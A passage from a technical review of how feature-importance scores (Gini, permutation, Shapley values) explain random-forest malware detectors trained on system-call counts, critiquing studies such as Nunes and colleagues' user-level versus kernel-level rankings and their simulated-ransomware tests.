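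Sutera and colleagues also prove that the local and global scores are both Shapley values in the idealised case of totally randomised trees, which Louppe and colleagues analysed. In these Shapley values, the value of a set of columns is the information it provides about the class. The difference may still be small in other forests. On images of handwritten digits, for example, the average correlation between the sizes of local Gini, path and TreeSHAP scores was close to 1.

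Signed scores need different treatment. In each tree, a column's path scores average exactly zero over the training rows, because a split that raises the malware share on one side lowers it on the other. Gini importance avoids this cancellation because it multiplies each path score by the run's class, which, as Loecher points out, makes it a covariance between the two. With Shapley values, the usual global score is the average absolute value. In the ten-run tree, this gives the following shares:

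| Global score, scaled | W | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average absolute Shapley value, path-dependent | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The average absolute Shapley value has no sign either, but plotting each run's Shapley value for a call against its call count shows the direction of the call's effect. If the values fall as the count rises, frequent use of that call moves the forest's prediction toward benign.

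### Shapley values and noise columns

D and R may be noise, yet they account for 45% of the total by Shapley values. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) found that in the simulation with one continuous column and four categorical ones, Shapley values also inflated the importance of columns with many distinct values, though less than Gini importance did. The forest splits on these columns, and each split changes its predictions. Taking absolute values prevents these changes from cancelling out.

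To correct this, he computes two sets of Shapley values for every row, one from the trees that trained on it (in-bag) and one from the trees that did not (out-of-bag). The two sets agree closely for an informative column. In one simulation, the in-bag values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-bag values for the only informative column, and at most 5% for the others. For each column, he fits a line through the origin that predicts the out-of-bag values from the in-bag values, then multiplies the in-bag values by the line's slope. This shrinks the scores of noise columns towards zero. He can then rescale the scores for each run so that they again add up to the prediction for that run.

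He tested the correction on the simulation with 50 columns of whole numbers, again using the AUC for telling informative columns from noise:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| Shapley values, all trees | 0.66 |
| Shapley values, out-of-bag trees only | 0.73 |
| Shapley values, shrunk | 0.89 |

On the Titanic data, he included the passengers' ID numbers, which should be irrelevant. For one passenger, the ID's Shapley value was the second largest, ahead of ticket class, but it was tiny after shrinking.

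An analyst may not always want this correction. Loecher says the inflated scores are a bias only if one wants to learn about the real world. If a noise column raised a program's malware probability, it is part of the reason for the alert, and shrinking its score would hide that. An analyst could also compare the two scores, since a high raw score and a low shrunk one for the same call suggest that the alert depends on something the forest memorised. But each column has a single slope for all runs, so the correction can't distinguish a call's good splits from its bad ones.

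### Objections to Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) objects that both ways of handling unknown columns have serious flaws. The conditional version can credit a column that the model ignores. Suppose a tree splits only on flag A, and flag B is an exact copy of A. For a malware run, the conditional version gives both flags +0.25. The background-data version gives A +0.50 and B nothing, but it has to evaluate the tree on rows where A and B differ, which no real program produces.

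Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the background-data version on causal grounds. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they measure. To find out what one input does, one should therefore set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do, which is how background data works. This argument is convincing if the question is why the detector gave its verdict. It doesn't show that a call that influenced the verdict is a sign of malware, and scores based on unrealistic rows can mislead. Kumar and colleagues describe models built to discriminate on real data but behave differently on unrealistic rows, which made their explanations look fair.

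Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, apply these objections to detectors that examine files without running them. They prove that if m columns carry the same information and the model uses only one, the conditional version of SHAP gives each column 1/m of the credit. The score of an unused column can also change sign between data sets. When they added exact copies of 20 columns, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit, while the detector's accuracy stayed the same.

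The proof is sound, but the experiment probably shows instead that interchangeable columns share the splits, as in the two-flag forest. TreeSHAP gives no credit to a column that no tree splits on, so the copies must have gained credit because the detector split on them. The consequence for an analyst is similar, since several related calls with small scores may together explain an alert. Adding their signed Shapley values gives a rough score for the group.

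Another objection is that a column can decide a verdict and still have a Shapley value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no columns. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both are 1, the first column alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second column's is 0.25. Revealing the first column raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is still hidden and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is already known, so the two effects cancel.

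One could reply that Shapley values explain a departure from the average, not which columns guarantee the output. Létoffé and colleagues prefer to keep the Shapley formula and change the value given to each set of columns. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) likewise argues that the flaws are no reason to abandon Shapley values. In a simple version, a set has the value 1 if knowing its columns guarantees the verdict, and 0 otherwise. For B1, knowing D and either W or R is enough, but no set without D is. D therefore gets 2/3, and W and R get 1/6 each. These scores show which calls the verdict depends on, but like Gini importance they have no sign.

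Kumar and colleagues also object that a large score doesn't show what would change the verdict. For example, W has a score of +0.15 for B1, but changing W to 0 would leave B1 benign, because it would then reach the test on R and pass. Raising D to 2 would change the verdict to malware. Shapley values average over many such changes, so the way to find the effect of a single change is to make it and run the forest again.

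The average output may also be the wrong baseline for a run. Choosing which runs to use as the background partly solves this. When B1 is compared with only the five malware runs, its scores are 0 for W, −0.90 for D and −0.10 for R. W no longer counts because writing into another process's memory doesn't distinguish B1 from most of the malware.

The method for calculating the scores is better established than their usefulness to people. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood Shapley plots and trusted them too much. They also cite one that found no evidence that such explanations helped users judge whether a prediction was correct, which is the judgement needed to decide whether an alert is false.

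### Local explanations in recent detectors

Recent behavioural detectors nevertheless use Shapley values. *eDySec* (2026) describes a deep-learning system that runs software packages from PyPI, the main public repository for Python, to find malicious ones. The paper shows how each feature's Shapley value moves the prediction from the average to the final output for representative benign and malicious packages. It then checks the explanations with LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's predictions on altered copies of one package's data. Agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that an explanation is an artefact of how it was calculated. But both methods describe the detector, so they would also agree if it had learned a quirk of the sandbox in which the packages ran.

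*Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) reports the features with the largest absolute Shapley values for each file that its static stage flags. The method also removes features whose contributions stay low during training. This reduces noise but could discard overlapping features that are useful together, or a rare feature that is decisive in a few files.

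For its run-time stage, the same system scores time slots in the recorded trace instead of features. An analyst can use these scores to see where in the run to look first. No explanation of a forest trained on call counts can show this, because the counts don't record when each call happened.

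## How system-call rankings change with the recording method, the data and the date

A Gini ranking describes one forest trained on one table, and the table depends on how, where and when someone recorded the programs. When Nunes and colleagues recorded the same 5,000 programs at user level and at kernel level, the forests trained on the two sets of recordings had only one call in common among their ten highest-ranked. They and others have still used such rankings to draw conclusions about how malware behaves.

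### The same programs recorded in two ways

Half of the 5,000 programs were malicious. These came from VirusShare, a malware collection, and included 1,846 Trojans. The benign half came from the download sites SourceForge and FileHippo, and the team checked them with VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. Each program ran for two minutes in a virtual machine with an internet connection and Windows XP, which was 18 years old when the study appeared. The team chose XP because it is easier to write a driver for its kernel.

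Cuckoo counted the calls at user level, and the team's driver counted the system calls of every process on the machine. Of the five types of classifier they trained on the counts, random forests were the most accurate with either recording:

| Recording | Whose calls it counts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo, user level | The tested program's | 94.0% | 0.984 |
| Driver, kernel level | The whole machine's | 95.2% | 0.986 |
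| Driver, kernel level | The tested program's and its child processes' | 92.3% | 0.978 |
| Cuckoo and whole-machine driver together | Both | 96.0% | 0.990 |

The driver gave higher accuracy than Cuckoo only when it recorded calls from the whole machine. When the team kept only the calls of the tested program and its child processes, accuracy fell below Cuckoo's. User-level recording therefore worked better for a single program, probably because it includes library calls that never reach the kernel.

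The user-level and whole-machine forests gave 93% of the programs the same label. This agreement and their accuracies imply that both forests misclassified roughly 1.9% of the programs, the whole-machine forest alone about 2.9%, and the user-level forest alone about 4.1%. Choosing the correct label whenever the two disagreed would give an accuracy of 98.1%, so the forest trained on both sets of counts achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

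The difference of 1.2 points between Cuckoo and the driver is small. Nunes and colleagues report a p-value below one in a billion for the difference in AUC, but their test treats 1,000 results from repeated cross-validation on the same programs as independent. More repetitions would make the p-value smaller without adding any programs. The test gives good evidence that the difference didn't depend on how they divided these 5,000 programs, but not that it would recur with other programs.

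### Gini importance against single-call performance

Nunes and colleagues ranked the calls for each forest in two ways. One ranking used scikit-learn's Gini importance. For the other, they trained a forest on one call at a time and measured its AUC. These are the top tens by Gini importance, with a note of which calls were also in the top ten by single-call AUC:

| Gini rank | Cuckoo | Also by single-call AUC | Kernel driver | Also by single-call AUC |
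|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GetSystemMetrics | Yes | NtWriteFile | No |
| 2 | FindResourceA | Yes | NtFlushVirtualMemory | No |
| 3 | LdrGetProcedureAddress | No | NtReadFile | No |
| 4 | LoadResource | Yes | NtUnlockFile | No |
| 5 | NtReadFile | No | NtOpenMutant | No |
| 6 | NtQueryInformationFile | Yes | NtLockFile | No |
| 7 | SetFileTime | Yes | NtNotifyChangeDirectoryFile | No |
| 8 | GetFileAttributesW | No | NtOpenEvent | Yes |
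| 9 | NtOpenSection | Yes | NtDeleteAtom | No |
| 10 | NtUnmapViewOfSection | Yes | NtQueryValueKey | No |

Seven of the ten Cuckoo calls are in both lists, so for these calls we have evidence besides the Gini score that the count separates malware from benign programs. Only one of the ten kernel calls is in both lists. Windows XP has about 280 system calls, so two random lists of ten would share at least one call about 30% of the time.

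The low agreement for the kernel data has several possible explanations. Four of the top ten calls by single-call AUC work with the registry. Programs often make these calls together, so the calls may have split the Gini credit. NtWriteFile and NtReadFile rank first and third by Gini importance, but programs make these calls in bulk, so their many distinct counts may have inflated their scores. Other calls may be useful only in combination, which a test of single calls can't detect. The team published its data, so anyone can compute permutation importance or a corrected Gini score to test these explanations.

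The choice of classifier also matters. Nunes and colleagues combined the built-in rankings of four classifiers, including the random forest. Only four of the forest's top ten Cuckoo calls were in the combined top ten, and GetSystemMetrics, the forest's first choice, was not among them. Six of the ten kernel calls were. (The paper also has a table whose caption describes it as the forest's built-in ranking, but according to the text it combines several classifiers, so it should not be cited as a Gini ranking.)

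### Evasive behaviour and general behaviour

Nunes and colleagues concluded that the user-level classifiers recognised malware mostly by its evasive behaviour, while the kernel-level ones relied on differences in general behaviour. They based this on what malware can do with the top-ranked calls. At user level, it can use GetSystemMetrics to check for a virtual machine, SetFileTime to hide that it has touched a file, NtUnmapViewOfSection to replace the code of a legitimate process with its own, and LoadResource to extract a payload hidden among a program's resources. The kernel lists contain mostly generic operations on files, memory, events and the registry.

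The first problem is that ordinary programs make all these calls too. They call GetSystemMetrics to get the screen size, LoadResource to load icons and text, and SetFileTime to restore the dates of files they unpack. The names can also be read in more than one way. Nunes and colleagues mention that malware can use NtSetInformationProcess, one of the top kernel calls by single-call AUC, to turn off a memory protection, yet they class the kernel lists as general. The first call in that list is NtQueryDebugFilterState, which someone going by its name could easily take for an anti-debugging check.

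Much of the difference between the lists also comes from what each tool can record. Six of Cuckoo's top ten are library functions, which the driver can't log under those names, so at most four calls could have been in both top tens. SetFileTime reaches the kernel as NtSetInformationFile, which programs also use to rename and delete files. If malware changed a file's dates in the same way during both recordings, Cuckoo would log SetFileTime, which looks evasive, while the driver would log NtSetInformationFile, which looks general.

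Gini importance has no sign, so a call can rank first because benign programs make it more often. This is a real possibility for several of the supposedly evasive calls. Moreira, de Sales and Moreira (2022), in *Understanding Ransomware Actions Through Behavioral Feature Analysis*, analysed Cuckoo recordings of 582 ransomware samples and 942 benign programs. Their columns show only whether a program made a call, and they scored each call by the share of ransomware that made it minus the share of benign programs that did:

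| Call | Evasive use suggested by Nunes and colleagues | Ransomware share minus benign share |
|---|---|---|
| GetSystemMetrics | Checking for a virtual machine | −0.34 |
| LoadResource | Extracting a hidden payload | −0.34 |
| NtDuplicateObject | Avoiding antivirus heuristics | −0.41 |
| SetUnhandledExceptionFilter | Checking for a debugger | +0.33 |

Three of the four calls were more common in benign programs. IsDebuggerPresent, which only checks for a debugger, was also more common in benign programs, with a score of −0.41. CreateDirectoryW had the most lopsided score, at −0.75. Moreira and colleagues suspect that many of the benign samples were installers, because these programs created directories and temporary files and read the registry keys that Windows uses to uninstall software.

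These signs may not carry over to the Cardiff data, where only 23 malicious programs were ransomware. Many programs on SourceForge and FileHippo also come as installers, and CreateDirectoryW was among the top ten Cuckoo calls by single-call AUC. The user-level forest may therefore have learned to recognise installers instead of evasion. Comparing how often malicious and benign programs made each call would show which class has the high counts.

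Nunes and colleagues don't report any correction for bias in the Gini scores. NtReadFile is in both Gini top tens, which they took as a sign that it is important regardless of the recording method. But it isn't in either top ten by single-call AUC. Cardinality bias alone could explain this pattern if NtReadFile has many distinct counts in both recordings. The pattern could also arise if NtReadFile is useful only in combination with other calls.

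The two recordings differ in both privilege level and scope. To separate the effects of these differences on accuracy, the team restricted the driver's log to the tested program, but they published no ranking for the restricted data. If its top calls resembled those for the whole machine, the difference from Cuckoo's ranking would probably be due to the privilege level, and otherwise to the scope. The team also suggests that some malware may have behaved differently in the two recordings because it detected Cuckoo's hooks but not the driver's.

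Their inference is best treated as a hypothesis. A direct test requires changing what a program does and checking whether the detector's classification changes, as later experiments with simulated ransomware did.

### The top fifty calls

Nunes and colleagues checked their rankings in another way, by training classifiers on the top ten calls, then the top twenty, and so on, and measuring the AUC each time. In most cases the AUC was lowest with ten calls and peaked at around 50, and further calls either added nothing or lowered it slightly. They show the curves for the kernel data and describe those for Cuckoo as very similar.

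This helps anyone building a detector, because recording 50 calls takes less work than recording nearly 300. It also shows that the rankings put enough informative calls near the top. The check doesn't validate the order within the top 50, however, and the interpretation in terms of evasion depends on the top ten. Both kernel rankings passed it although their top tens share only one call, so quite different lists can do equally well.

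The check also does not show that the remaining calls are unrelated to malware, since many of them may repeat information already in the top 50. For the same reason, 50 randomly chosen calls might have performed almost as well. A comparison with random lists would have shown how much the ranking contributed.

The team also tested how many programs they needed. The AUC levelled off at about 1,000 programs, so they considered 2,500 more than enough. This result is convincing for accuracy, but the ranking of calls can keep changing after that point, particularly among calls that can replace one another.

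### Importance as a way to choose what to record

In *PARIS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Gini importance to decide which calls a detector should record on a user's computer. They avoided hooks, partly because newer versions of Windows make it harder to modify the kernel. Instead, they used Event Tracing for Windows, a built-in logging system that can report the chain of library functions that led to each system call. Recording all of these chains adds too much overhead for continuous use.

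The detector looks for particular malicious activities, such as logging keystrokes, capturing the screen or opening a remote shell. To obtain examples, the team installed 21 remote-access Trojans, which let an attacker control a computer from elsewhere, and carried out 105 such activities with them. They then reduced the data in several steps:

1. They dropped functions that occur next to very many other functions in the chains, since these tend to be routine steps such as starting a thread.
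2. They dropped one of two functions that nearly always occur together, such as GetMessageW and the function it calls, NtUserGetMessage.
3. They dropped uninformative chains and compressed loops.
4. They trained a random forest on how often each function occurred, and kept only the functions above the 95th percentile of importance.
5. They sent only the resulting counts to the detection server.

The importance step reduced the data from 31% to 20% of its original volume, and sending only counts reduced it to about 1%. In the team's comparison, PARIS was 95.0% accurate, compared with 93.6% for a detector that used the full chains.

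Wang and colleagues don't report testing the importance scores for bias. They chose the threshold by checking accuracy on a validation set, where dropping more than 95% of the functions did not reduce it. This is nearly the right test for their purpose, because they need a set of functions that works and don't claim that the order describes malware. Removing near-duplicate functions first also keeps them from dividing the importance score between them, as the kernel's registry calls may have done in the Cardiff study.

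The selection seems to have favoured frequent functions. It kept about 5% of the functions but almost two thirds of the data present at that stage, so those functions must have been far more common than average. Frequent functions may well be the informative ones, but cardinality bias would favour them even if they were not.

Bias matters more in this use if malware changes, because a detector can't learn from a function it no longer records, and a rare function can score low even if it is a clear sign of malice. Most of the Trojans opened websites through a function in the library shell32.dll, but some in the test set used ieframe.dll instead, and PARIS detected only 70% of these activities. The detector with full chains also detected 70%, so the selection didn't cause the misses; both detectors had learned from too few ways of opening websites.

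### A total count at the top

Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026), in *What Malware Actually Does*, used a random forest's importance scores to describe how malware behaves after it infects a computer. They ran programs in CAPE and turned each recording into a graph. The nodes are processes, files, registry keys, network addresses and API functions, and the edges are interactions between them, such as a process reading a registry key. They computed 55 columns from each graph, mostly counts of nodes and edges and figures derived from those counts. The forest classified 94.7% of the test programs correctly.

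The total number of interactions between processes and API functions had by far the highest Gini importance, followed by the number of registry reads. Andam and colleagues concluded that counts of interactions are more informative than counts of entities, and that malware systematically searches the registry to examine its surroundings and ensure it survives a restart. They report no test for bias.

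Interaction counts would likely score highly even if they were no more informative than node counts, partly because they probably have many more distinct values than most node counts do. The median number of files was one in every malware family, and the median number of processes was between one and five.

Second, the table contains each node count three times, as the count itself, its logarithm and the sum of the node values. The logarithm gives a decision tree the same splits as the count, and the sum equals the count because every node has the value one. The importance is therefore divided among three columns, while each interaction count appears only once. Adding the scores of the three copies would give a fairer comparison.

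Another of their experiments provides better evidence for the first conclusion. Classifiers trained on the five node counts alone had an accuracy of 91.3%, and those trained on all 55 columns reached 94.2%. The additional columns therefore helped on new programs. The copies among them can't have contributed any information, but the improvement could have come from the interaction counts or the ratios between node counts, which were also among the additional columns.

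The conclusion about the registry has the same weakness as the interpretation of GetSystemMetrics. In all three malware samples that the paper describes in detail, the registry reads concentrated on settings for .NET, Microsoft's framework for running programs. Benign .NET programs also read such settings when they start. A high count of registry reads may therefore partly reflect the malware's use of .NET.

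A total count is particularly hard to interpret because it depends on how long a program runs and how much it does, regardless of what it does. Malware that detects the sandbox and stops will have a low total. Andam and colleagues removed programs that had called fewer than two different functions, which left 26% of the malware and 60% of the benign programs. The filter excluded all 200 samples of one family, Phorpiex. The ranking therefore describes only malware that called at least two different functions in CAPE. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether this malware made more or fewer calls than the benign programs.

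### What the sandbox and the sample collection add

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* shows how much a detector can depend on the machine where its training programs ran. The study used traces from two commercial sandboxes and from the computers of an antivirus company's customers, recorded in 2018. With the threshold set so that 1% of benign programs caused a false alarm, the best detectors found these shares of the malware:

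| Trained on | Tested on | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' computers | About 17% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | About 49% |

The team's improvements raised the last two figures to 22% and 52%. Even moving to another sandbox reduced detection, from 95.0% to 70.4% when a detector trained in the first sandbox classified traces from the second, and from 92.6% to 48.5% in the other direction.

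Over 100 sandbox artefacts were part of the cause. These features appeared only in malware traces but came from the sandbox's configuration and installed software. One file name starting with "SogouExp" occurred for 9% of the samples in the first sandbox, all of them malware. It never occurred in the second sandbox, and on users' computers it occurred for 0.2% of samples, all benign. A detector trained on traces from the first sandbox could learn that this file indicates malware.

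These detectors were neural networks that read words from the traces, including file names, so the percentages don't apply directly to forests trained on call counts. But software installed in a sandbox can affect call counts too. Corrected importance scores wouldn't reveal this artefact, because the out-of-bag rows come from the same sandbox and the artefact separates the classes just as well in those rows.

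Checking the ten highest-ranked features might not expose a sandbox artefact either. About 74% of the samples in that sandbox's training data were malware. If a flag is set for 9% of all samples, and all of those are malicious, splitting on it can remove at most 3.6% of the Gini impurity at the root. A forest could rely on dozens of such artefacts, each with a modest score. The reliable check is to test the forest on runs from a different machine and compute permutation importance there.

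Trace length was also misleading. Detectors trained in a sandbox gave the shortest traces higher malware scores, because malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early. This improved detection in the sandbox but worsened it on users' computers, where short traces are not a sign of malware. The total call count, which ranked highest in the study by Andam and colleagues, could reflect the same difference in trace length. Their filter removes the most extreme cases, but they suspect that one of the remaining families, XWorm, limited its activity because it had detected the sandbox.

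The choice of programs matters as much as the choice of machine. An antivirus product usually applies behavioural detection only to programs that simpler checks couldn't classify. When the team matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test data to that on users' computers, detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2% with the same detector and sandbox.

Benign programs on users' computers were also harder to classify. Nearly 8% of them came from Microsoft, and almost all of these were updates for its antivirus program, Windows Defender. Such updates make sensitive changes to the system, and the sandbox test data contained only two of them. Adding more would probably lower the rank of any call that both malware and security updates make often.

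In each of the Windows studies, the choice of programs may also affect the rankings. Andam and colleagues took all their malware from one collection and their benign programs from four others, and they acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect the source. Wang and colleagues deliberately included benign programs that behave like their Trojans, such as the remote-access tool TeamViewer. A function that merely indicates remote control should therefore rank lower than it would if the Trojans were compared only with text editors.

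### Changes over the years

Rankings can also go out of date. In 2019, Guerra-Manzanares, Nõmm and Bahsi, in *In-depth Feature Selection and Ranking for Automated Detection of Mobile Malware*, compared 1,000 Android malware samples from 2010 to 2012 and 1,000 from 2016 to 2018 with the same 1,000 benign apps. They counted the first 2,000 system calls of each app in an emulator. They ranked the calls by Fisher's score, which compares the difference between the classes' average counts with the spread within each class. Unlike Gini importance, it treats each call separately and doesn't depend on a forest's splits. These are the scores of the seven strongest calls, and of two whose scores crossed the team's threshold of 0.15:

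| System call | Older malware | Newer malware | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock_gettime | 0.84 | 1.11 | +0.27 |
| munmap | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.18 |
| readlinkat | 0.69 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| connect | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
| mmap2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | −0.16 |
| prctl | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| madvise | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| futex | 0.30 | Below 0.15 | Down by over 0.15 |
| mprotect | Below 0.15 | 0.19 | Up by over 0.04 |

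The same seven calls ranked highest in both periods, with clock_gettime, which reads the time, in first place. Most of the change was lower in the ranking, where the number of calls above the threshold fell from 21 to 12, and mprotect was the only new one. The strongest calls in a 2012 ranking would still have been the strongest a few years later, but most of them would have worked less well than the ranking suggested.

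Decision trees trained on the counts of all 212 system calls were 97% accurate for the older malware and 93% for the newer. With clock_gettime alone, accuracy rose slightly, from 87% for the older malware to 89% for the newer.

Permissions changed more. Guerra-Manzanares and colleagues ranked them by the Gini impurity left after splitting on each. Splitting on the permission to read the phone's state left an impurity of 0.32 for the older malware and 0.45 for the newer. The classes were balanced, so the impurity before the split was 0.50, and the reduction shrank from 0.18 to 0.05. Permissions are binary, so differences in cardinality can't explain the change.

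The team concluded that malware had become more similar to benign apps. This is plausible, but all the benign apps were from 2017 and 2018. The older malware differed from them in age as well as in purpose, and some of its distinctive calls may reflect only older versions of Android and its programming libraries. The two sets of malware also came from different collections. Comparing the older malware with benign apps from the same years would show how much of the apparent drift was due to age. The team left the effect of changes in benign apps to later work.

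## Testing a ranking by changing what the program does

If certain calls drive a detector's verdicts, changing those calls should change some verdicts. For example, if NtDelayExecution matters, some programs should get a different verdict when they sleep more or less often. A Gini score can't confirm this because it only describes how the trees separated the training runs. Testing it requires changing how often a program sleeps and running the detector again.

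A ranking can be tested by changing either the rows of data or the programs themselves. Shuffling a column changes only one count per run, while changing a program alters many. If a program sleeps longer during a two-minute run, it has less time to read and write files, so those counts fall too. If counting stops at 2,500 calls, as in Merilehto's table, every extra call pushes out a later one. Editing rows tests the forest as a mathematical function, while editing programs tests how the detector would treat software that can exist. However, if editing a program changes the verdict, several calls could be responsible.

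### Ransomware with an adjustable wait

Nunes, Burnap and colleagues ran the main test of this kind in *Bane or Boon* (2022). Their 2019 rankings had suggested that user-level detectors recognise malware by its evasive behaviour, so they created simulated ransomware whose evasiveness they could adjust. They trained six types of classifier on call counts from 2,500 real ransomware samples, most written between 2008 and 2016, and 2,500 benign programs. Each program ran for two minutes on Windows XP, and Cuckoo and the team's kernel driver again recorded its calls. In cross-validation, the random forest was 96.7% accurate with the Cuckoo data and 96.6% with the kernel data.

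The simulated ransomware only encrypted files and waited between one file and the next. Waiting represented evasion, because malware often stays idle to outlast the analysis. The waits ranged from a millionth of a second to 57 seconds, and the team ran each version ten times. They made four sets of 1,500 samples:

- The Java set came from Amsel, an existing malware simulator written in Java.
- The clock set did the same things but was written in C, and it waited by checking the time over and over.
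- The Sleep set differed from the clock set only in waiting through the Windows function Sleep, which calls NtDelayExecution.
- The Windows encryption set also used Sleep, but it encrypted the files with functions supplied by Windows.

The team trained each classifier 1,000 times on all the real programs and averaged its results on the simulated ones. The random forest flagged these shares as malware:

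| Set | Kernel data | Pattern by waiting time | Cuckoo data | Pattern by waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 58.1% | Some flagged even at the shortest waits | 62.9% | Flagged less as waits grew |
| Clock | 73.6% | Flagged below 1 s and above 2 s, but not between | 12.7% | Mostly benign |
| Sleep | 40.0% | Mostly benign below 2 s, flagged above 10 s | 31.2% | Benign at short waits, flagged at long ones |
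| Windows encryption | 67.9% | Flagged up to 2 s, benign from 2 to 25 s, then inconsistent | 31.0% | Scattered |

The overall percentages depend heavily on how the team spaced the waits. They increased the wait in steps of 0.01 seconds up to one second, so about 1,000 of the 1,500 samples in each set waited a second or less. A detector that flagged every longer wait and nothing else would score only about 33%. The forest's 31.2% on the Sleep set is therefore compatible with a strong tendency to flag long waits, and its 67.9% on the Windows encryption set comes mostly from samples with short waits.

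Nunes and colleagues concluded that classifiers generally labelled a sample malicious only if its waits lasted two seconds or more. For the random forest, only the two results on the Sleep set fit this conclusion well. The forest showed the opposite tendency on the Java set with Cuckoo data. On the Windows encryption set with kernel data, it flagged samples with the shortest waits but not those with somewhat longer ones.

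The test sets also contained no harmless programs, so a high percentage could mean either that the forest recognised ransomware or that it would flag any small program with so few kinds of call. Testing a harmless program that copied files and waited in the same way would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### More waiting means less file activity

A longer waiting time makes the simulated ransomware idle more and perform far fewer file reads and writes, and a detector could respond to either change. In a two-minute run, the program can encrypt at most two files with a wait of 57 seconds, but over a hundred with a wait of one second.

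In the Sleep set, longer waits reduce the number of calls to NtDelayExecution. The program calls Sleep once per file, however long the wait, so a sample that is idle for nearly the whole run makes only a couple of these calls. If the forest flags such a sample, a high count of the "evasive" call can't be the reason.

Low file activity in the real ransomware is a plausible alternative explanation. Nunes first ran these experiments for his doctoral thesis, *Comparing the utility of User-level and Kernel-level data for Dynamic Malware Analysis* (2019), which groups the Cuckoo calls by purpose. File operations made up 47% of calls in benign programs but only 20% in real ransomware, perhaps because much of the ransomware never started encrypting. In the Sleep set, they made up 97%. A simulated program that encrypts quickly is therefore unlike the real ransomware in the training data, and its share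 of file operations is closer to that of benign software.

The 2022 paper offers the same explanation for its nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a program according to the training programs most similar to it. On the clock set with Cuckoo data, this classifier flagged samples that waited more than a second. Of its ten most informative calls, the simulated programs made only NtReadFile and NtWriteFile, and at long waits their counts for these two calls came closer to those of real ransomware. The result is better evidence that the classifier associates ransomware with using few files than that it recognises ransomware by evasive behaviour, though the paper draws the latter conclusion.

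When the simulated program is idle, the kernel driver records mostly Windows' background activity. If many real ransomware samples stopped early in the sandbox, a classifier trained on the kernel data could have learned to treat an inactive machine as a sign of malware. Running the classifier on data recorded with no test program running would show whether it had.

To separate waiting from file activity, one could change the idle time without changing how many files the program encrypts, either by lengthening the run or by keeping the run fixed and adding waits only after the last file.

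### How the Java runtime misled the first test

Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, had the highest accuracy on real programs. With Cuckoo data, it flagged all 1,500 samples in the Java set, whatever the waiting time. When the team rewrote the simulator in C with the same encryption and waits, gradient boosting flagged none of the samples in the clock set.

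The Java version's extra calls are the likely reason. A Java program runs inside the Java virtual machine, which loads libraries, manages memory and creates temporary folders for the program. The Java simulator therefore made many of the classifier's top-ranked calls, including LdrGetProcedureAddress, NtProtectVirtualMemory and CreateDirectoryW, none of which appear in its own code. Java programmers don't directly choose which system calls their programs make, so Java was a poor language for testing a detector that counts them.

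Nunes and colleagues interpret this as further evidence of reliance on evasion, since malware can use several of these calls to hide, but the virtual machine made them for ordinary reasons. The 100% result shows that the classifier responds to some combination of calls that the Java runtime makes, so it might also flag harmless Java programs. The 2019 interpretation has the same weakness because it also inferred the purpose of calls from their names.

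### What the results mean for the 2019 reading

AdaBoost, another method that combines many small trees, gives the best support for the 2019 reading of the user-level rankings, because its ranking correctly indicated which change to the program would affect its detection rate. Of its top ten calls for Cuckoo data, only NtDelayExecution appeared in the Sleep set. AdaBoost flagged 32.1% of that set but only 3.1% of the clock set, which waits without this call. Replacing the encryption method instead left the rate at 32.1%.

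Even this comparison changes more than one system call count. Programs in the clock set check the time continuously during each wait, and in the thesis these checks dominated their Cuckoo recordings. AdaBoost's result may be due to the missing NtDelayExecution calls, or the huge number of clock calls may have made the rows look unlike any ransomware in its training data.

Another accurate prediction was unrelated to evasion. The linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted call counts, had CryptEncrypt among its top ten calls for Cuckoo data. It flagged 31.4% of the Sleep set and 100% of the Windows encryption set, the only set that made this call. This user-level classifier was using a call directly related to the harm ransomware does. It was also a poor detector, with 75.3% accuracy on real programs.

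The kernel results only partly support the other part of the 2019 interpretation, that kernel-level classifiers rely on general behaviour. On the Sleep set, most classifiers trained on kernel data flagged long waits but not short ones, much like those trained on Cuckoo data. The 2022 paper therefore says that kernel data also leads classifiers to use evasive behaviour, although it describes their top calls as a mixture of file handling and evasion. Some of the best-scoring kernel classifiers flagged both very short and very long waits but not those in between. The paper suggests that these classifiers respond to any large departure from normal behaviour, which is closer to the team's 2019 conclusion.

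The kernel results on the clock set may also contain a timing error. The program's clock counts whole seconds. If the program rounded the waits down, waits below one second would have been skipped, and waits between one and two seconds would all have been the same length. That would explain why the forest's verdicts changed at almost exactly one and two seconds. In the thesis, Nunes noticed that clock samples sometimes made more file calls than Sleep samples with the same nominal wait.

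The paper's claim that kernel data produces more robust classifiers is doubtful for the forest. Across the three sets written in C, the forest's detection rate varied by 34 percentage points with kernel data and 19 with Cuckoo data. Of the six classifiers, three varied less with kernel data and three varied more. The forest flagged more samples with kernel data in each of these sets, but without harmless programs for comparison, that isn't necessarily better.

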